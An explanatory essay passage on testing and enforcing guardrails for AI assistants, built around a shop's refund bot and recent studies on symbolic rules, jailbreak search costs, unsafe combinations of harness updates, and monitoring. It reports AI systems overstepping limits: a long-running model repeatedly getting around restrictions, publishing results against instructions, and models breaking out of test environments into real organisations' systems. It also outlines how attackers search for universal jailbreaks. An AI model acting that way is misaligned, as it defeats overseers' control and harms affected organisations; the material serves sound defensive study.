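This argument assumes that the model can apply the code reliably, that the recipient can decode the result, and that the filter reads only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say the argument does not apply to a filter that also considers the input. A person reading a chat message might know such a code, but the shop's payment system interprets every refund request in one fixed way, so a request for €40 pays €40 whatever the customer and the model have agreed.

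An extreme remedy is to allow only inputs and outputs from a list approved in advance. The provider could then in principle check every combination, but the model would become little more than a large lookup table. A less restrictive option is to let the assistant write freely but limit the actions it can take.

### Exact rules for a narrow system

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) study guardrails of this kind, which they call symbolic, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code that applies an exact rule, such as comparing a customer number with the owner of a ticket. They contrast it with a neural guardrail, which uses a model to judge whether something is safe, so it can reduce violations but not rule them out.

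Only a written rule can be put into code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 collections of safety and security tests for AI agents and found that 49 gave the agent no safety rules. Another 19 gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without explaining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to check, and the other five were unclear.

They then examined the rules of three benchmarks one by one:

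| Benchmark | Assistant's job | Rules that code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice control in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| All three | | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 need only simple checks, such as validating a tool call or asking the user to press a confirmation button. The other five need more complex methods, such as tracking where information goes or requiring actions to happen in a certain order.

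The 74% is a share of written rules, not of harmful cases. Two of the three policies came from the few benchmarks with precise rules, so the share would probably be lower for typical policies. The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to write one. A hospital might choose different rules.

Four kinds of rule were hard to enforce in code: rules about the assistant's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but that is a different rule, and it would reject a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

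### Effects on violations and task success

Hong and colleagues ran the three benchmarks with and without symbolic guardrails. In both conditions, the agent's instructions contained the full policy. A violation means that at least one action in a task broke a rule that the guardrails could enforce:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Violations without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
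|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with users who try to break the rules, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every row because the code rejects every tool call that breaks one of its rules. If the code is correct, the zero rate is guaranteed for those rules rather than estimated from a sample. This guarantee does not cover other rules. For the medical benchmark, the researchers put only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules into code, mostly because ten others required medical knowledge they lacked.

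The assistant's compliance with its policy rose from 83% to 97% on CAR-bench's own measure, which partly relies on a model as judge. The remaining 3% may be violations of rules the code does not cover, or mistakes by the judge.

The guardrails did not reduce task success in any comparison. The improvements were statistically significant on CAR-bench, and on MedAgentBench when compared with the same tools without guardrails. The improvements on τ²-Bench were not statistically significant, and for GPT-5 the difference was one task. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents did better because a blocked action returned an error message explaining the problem, so the agent could try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

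A guarantee holds only if the code receives correct information. To check who owns a ticket, the airline guardrail compares the ticket's owner with a user number, but the agent supplies that number. If a customer misled the agent into entering the real owner's number, the check would pass. The shop can avoid this by taking the customer's identity from the login system and never from the model.

### A refund limit in code

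Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid for it. It puts this rule in the payment system:

```
refund(order, amount):
    if amount is not a whole number above 0: refuse
    if order.refunded + amount > order.paid: refuse
    order.refunded = order.refunded + amount
    pay amount to order.original_card in order.currency
```

Amounts are in the smallest unit of the order's currency, such as cents. The total refunded starts at zero. Each refund that passes the second check keeps the total at or below what the customer paid, and each refusal leaves it unchanged. The total can therefore never exceed what the customer paid, however many requests arrive.

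This short proof covers every conversation, including the 10^30 that nobody could test. It doesn't depend on the customer's wording, the reply the model sampled or the number of accounts involved, because the code uses only the order and the amount.

The proof holds only if the database processes one refund per order at a time. Otherwise, if two requests for €40 arrive at the same moment, both might read a refunded total of zero before either updates it, and the shop would pay €80. The assistant must also be unable to change the recorded price, the refunded total or the original card, or to pay out money in any other way.

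| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Assistant requests €400 for the €40 kettle | Settled: the code refuses |
| Customer gets a €40 refund and asks again from another account | Settled: the code refuses the second refund |
| Assistant confuses euros and yen | Settled: the order record determines the currency |
| Another agent has changed the card on the order | Settled: the money goes to the card that paid |
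| Customer falsely claims that the kettle is broken | Open: the code allows €40 |
| Customer is owed €40 but the assistant requests €4 | Open: the code allows €4 |
| Someone requests a refund on another customer's order | Open: the code doesn't check who is asking |
| Assistant promises a refund but never requests it | Open: the code never runs |
| Assistant issues a €400 voucher | Open: vouchers need their own limit |

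In the fourth case, two agents were safe separately but unsafe together. The shop can settle this case without analysing every combination of agents, because all refunds go through the same code.

Other exact rules could settle some of the open cases. Checking the order against the logged-in customer's number would stop refunds on other people's orders, and a lower limit could send large refunds to an employee for approval. No code can tell from a message whether a kettle is broken. The shop could ask for a photo or for the kettle itself, but a person or a model would have to judge the evidence.

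The refund limit is an external check that needs far less computing power than the model, yet it never fails at its one task. This is consistent with the theorems of Ball and colleagues, because the code prevents one easily defined harmful action and does not try to recognise harmful prompts or replies.

Listed, use-weighted and worst-case coverage are all 100% for refunds above the price paid and all zero for false claims within the limit. If the shop receives 700 requests for refunds above the price paid and 300 such false claims in a month, its use-weighted coverage over both is 70%. If every false claim is for a €40 kettle, the shop loses at most €12,000.

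## Why do new gaps appear after release?

The proof for the shop's refund limit holds as long as nobody changes the payment system. Most of the shop's other guardrails have been tested but not proven. The test results apply to the cases the testers tried, on the system as it was then, with every check running. After release, adversaries look for cases the testers missed, the shop updates its software, and some checks may not run when the servers are busy.

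### Searching for what the tests missed

Suppose one in 1,000 ways of wording a false refund claim gets past a shop's filters. A customer who picks one wording at random succeeds 0.1% of the time. An adversary who keeps trying new wordings needs about 1,000 attempts to find one that works, and can then reuse it. The average failure rate determines how long this search takes, but not how often the adversary succeeds afterwards. Forecasts based on ordinary traffic don't account for this kind of repeated search.

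In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, ran such a search on four leading models under the same conditions (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI started from 67 known building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and ran 1,500 of these. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

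The harmful requests covered five fields: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per field and continued only with the attacks that succeeded on at least half.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among the tester's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
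|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The tester's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds of attack did best in the same fields, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise helps testers exploit the same weak points more effectively rather than find different ones. But both kinds used the same building blocks, so the tester had little chance to find a different kind of weakness.

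### Cost to break

The last column is the cost to break. In simplified form, it is

c / q

where c is the cost of trying one attack and q is the share of attacks that work. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so $58 corresponds to roughly $4 per attack tried. The published figures also correct for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

Unlike an average success rate, this measure describes how much effort an adversary needs to find a working attack, which can be compared with what the adversary would gain. If a search costs €280 and each false refund brings in €40, the search pays for itself after seven refunds. The shop can make the search unprofitable without changing the filter by limiting each card to three unreviewed refunds a month.

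However, the attacker pays for the search only once. If an attack costs $278 to find and works on 1,000 requests, that is about 28 cents per request, and less if other people copy it. An attacker who wants dangerous information can also choose the least protected model, so making one model expensive to break doesn't help much if another can be broken for $58.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools. They show how hard a working attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. People without those tools might spend more, and experts might spend less.

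### What "held" means

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks. If we treat the 1,000 random attacks as a random sample, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of possible attacks that are universal, which is 300,000 in a collection of 100 million. The tester's 500 failed attacks are further evidence that the true number is much lower, but they don't change the bound because they aren't a random sample.

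Timm and colleagues also deliberately excluded from their search all attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They write that passing their tests does not guarantee that a model is secure.

Three automated evaluators together decided whether an attack had succeeded. In a check of 600 replies against human labels, they missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the measured rate to reach 75%. In biology the evaluators missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because an earlier Grok model did have universal attacks in biology. Still, a count of zero universal attacks is weaker evidence in biology than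 for cyberattacks, where the evaluators missed 11.4%.

"Held" therefore means that one search, with a particular size and judge, found nothing. This result is useful for comparing models, because the same search found hundreds of universal attacks on the other two.

### Updates that are safe one at a time

The results also apply only to the versions that FAR.AI tested. Ten of FAR.AI's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the number of universal attacks was similar or higher for Grok 4.5. Tests of the older version would therefore have misled a customer about Grok 4.5 in biology, and could not have shown in which other fields the number would rise.

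A company can also change a system without changing the model. Engineers call the prompts, memory, tools and stored procedures around a model its harness. Some agents now update their own harness as they work, for example by saving a lesson from one task to use in the next.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets a new tool for sending vouchers, and in tests it never sends one without permission. The assistant also saves a note that complaints about late parcels usually end with €10 in compensation. It couldn't pay that compensation without the tool, but with both the tool and the note, it may start sending vouchers that nobody approved.

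Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in agents running on the open model Qwen3-32B. Published self-improvement methods generated the updates, with no attacker involved. For each request and pair of updates, the researchers ran four versions of the agent: the original, two with one update each, and one with both. They kept a pair only if the original was safe and each update was safe and useful on its own. They then counted a failure if it appeared only with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination had caused it.

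They also tested triples, which took eight versions each. Here a failure counted only if every single update and every pair was safe.

| Test collection | Pairs that passed separately | Unsafe together | Triples whose parts all passed | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

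Spera proved that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined, and these are real examples. The triples also show that testing every pair of updates is not enough.

The percentages don't measure how often this happens in deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim they do. The AgentDojo figure comes from 60 variants of one banking request and only ten pairs of updates, so a few bad pairs could account for most of the 22 failures. Agent-SafetyBench left only 11 usable cases. The lowest rate, 1.5%, comes from the broadest set of tasks.

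The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of updates. Suppose the harness has n memory items, n prompts and n tools, and a combination takes at most one of each kind. There are then 3n² + n³ combinations of two or three items, which is 1,300 for n = 10 and 1,030,000 for n = 100. One new tool adds 120 combinations when n = 10 and 10,200 when n = 100.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of the combinations that could matter. When an update arrives, a program proposes new combinations with related items already on the map, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are in use. Once every item in a mapped combination is in use, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

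| Method | Failures left, AgentDojo | Failures left, Agent-SafetyBench | Failures left, Agent Security Bench | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Retest the whole harness after updates | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 seconds |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80–140 seconds |
| Monitor with a map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 seconds |

Retesting after updates left 12 of the 43 failures, because a retest reveals a bad combination only if the test tasks happen to use all its parts. The monitor left three of them and checked only 20 to 34% of actions, but it can't catch a combination missing from its map. Its safety check also used the same criteria the benchmarks use to define a failure, and a shop would have none that exact for its own assistant.

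### Which tests a change makes void

After a change, the shop can keep a test result only if the change affects nothing that the result depended on.

| Change | Results the shop has to replace | Results it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Rates of harmful replies, complete conversations, forecasts, coverage of the whole stack | A separate input filter's decisions on stored messages |
| New tool, or more permissions for an old one | Conversations in which the assistant could use the tool, and checks of combined permissions | Filters' decisions on stored text |
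| New input filter | That filter's coverage and false blocks, and its joint misses with other guardrails | The model's replies to messages that both the old and new filters pass unchanged |
| New output filter | That filter's coverage and false blocks, its joint misses, and everything that follows a changed decision | The model's replies up to that point |

Replacing the model undermines earlier test results more than any other change because it changes the probability of every reply. An output filter will still make the same decisions on stored replies, but the new model may write different replies. A guardrail that reads the model's internal activations needs complete retesting because those activations change with the model.

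Changing a filter takes less work, because the shop can run its stored messages and replies through the new one. The shop then needs new tests for messages that the old filter blocked and the new one lets through, because the model has never answered them in the complete system and no later component has received its replies.

When an assistant gets a new tool, the old tests don't cover the new combinations the tool makes possible, because nothing in those tests calls for using it. The tests may all still pass, which can make the tool look like a small change.

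The refund limit survives all four changes, provided that the new tool can't alter the order record or pay out money by another route.

### Checks that never ran

An unchanged guardrail can still miss harmful content if the server sometimes fails to run it. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) reports on a load test, which measures how a system behaves under heavy traffic. The test comes from *Project Iris*, a 30 November 2026 post by Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. With 64 simultaneous users, the server's standard method of clearing memory dropped 18.38% of the safety checks. With protected memory, the server generated about 60 million tokens over six hours without missing a check.

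When a check gives no answer, coverage depends on whether the system lets the message through or blocks it. Suppose a filter stops 97% of harmful messages when it runs, but the server drops 18.38% of checks regardless of content. If the system lets unchecked messages through, coverage falls to 0.8162 × 97%, or 79%, and the share of harmful messages that get through rises from 3% to 21%. If it blocks them, it also blocks 18% of harmless messages. A test that sends one message at a time would not reveal either problem.

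The engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) explains that guardrails are often the first part to overload because companies tend to give them only a fraction of the main model's computing capacity. When traffic surges, their queue fills first and the checks may time out, with consequences that nobody planned. Several guardrails on the same overloaded server can also fail together. The post recommends running load tests with the guardrails switched on.

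A check may also be missing from one route into the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

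Those figures measure how much traffic went unchecked, not how much harm it caused. No test of the classifiers' accuracy could have revealed the problem. To find it, a company has to compare the number of exchanges on every route with the number of checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related fix, new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

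### Can repairs make up for incomplete testing?

Many developers reply that testing doesn't have to find every gap if they can find and close the rest quickly after release. They monitor real use, issue fast patches and offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The loss from a gap is then roughly

harmful uses per day × days until the repair × loss per use

If thieves obtain 100 false refunds a day at €40 each, and the shop takes four days to notice and close the gap, it loses €16,000. Closing the gap in two days would cut the loss to €8,000, and responding faster may be cheaper than finding the gap in advance.

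OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear example. The company let some of its staff use a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model repeatedly got around restrictions to finish its tasks, in ways that existing tests had not revealed. Some individual steps looked acceptable, but OpenAI would not have approved the result. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the work.

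OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The company concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The episode is good evidence that limited release can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence about misuse, because the users were OpenAI's own staff rather than adversaries trying to bypass the safeguards.

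Monitoring after a public release can also find misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation for harm right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both methods missed. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

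Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and used the experience to strengthen its safeguards. That statement can't cover any activity Anthropic didn't identify.

Bug bounties pay people to search for gaps the way an adversary would. The paid testers who got past Anthropic's combined classifier searched this way, and ordinary traffic might never have revealed the gaps they found. But someone who can earn more from a gap than from the bounty has a reason not to report it. A bounty that produces no reports doesn't show that there are no gaps, just as a model that "held" in testing may still have them.

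Each repair also changes the system. If the shop makes its output filter stricter after a theft, it has to measure again how often the filter blocks legitimate output, and the assistant may respond to the extra refusals by trying other actions. A hurried patch can open a gap that the original tests would have caught.

### Harms that repair comes too late for

Fixing a gap only prevents later harm, so it works best when each use of the gap does little damage and someone notices soon. A monitor also has more chances to catch repeated misuse. If it has an independent 94% chance of flagging each serious conversation, someone who needs three conversations has about a 0.02% chance of avoiding a flag in all three. But someone who needs only one has a 6% chance of avoiding a flag, and if the flag comes after the reply, the user already has the answer.

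Information is especially hard to take back once it is public. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model posted a result on a public website although it had been instructed to share it only inside the company. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries in a programming contest cited it. The leak did little harm because the result was a faster way to train a small language model, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the post had contained private data or instructions for a weapon.

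Some failures also go unnoticed until someone looks for them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this disclosure prompted the company to review its old test records. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

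A gap may never be repaired if no single event looks harmful, as when answers given to unconnected accounts are each permitted but together provide forbidden information. Repairs may also fail to reach every copy of a system. A developer can update a model that runs on its own servers, but can't force an update on someone who has downloaded the model and removed its guardrails.

A wrong €40 refund is a small loss for the shop, which can record the error and stop it from recurring. Sending a customer's home address to a stranger, or giving unsafe advice about a faulty electric kettle, may do lasting harm the first time it happens. The shop can therefore rely more on monitoring to catch refund errors and use more of its testing time before release on leaked addresses and dangerous advice.
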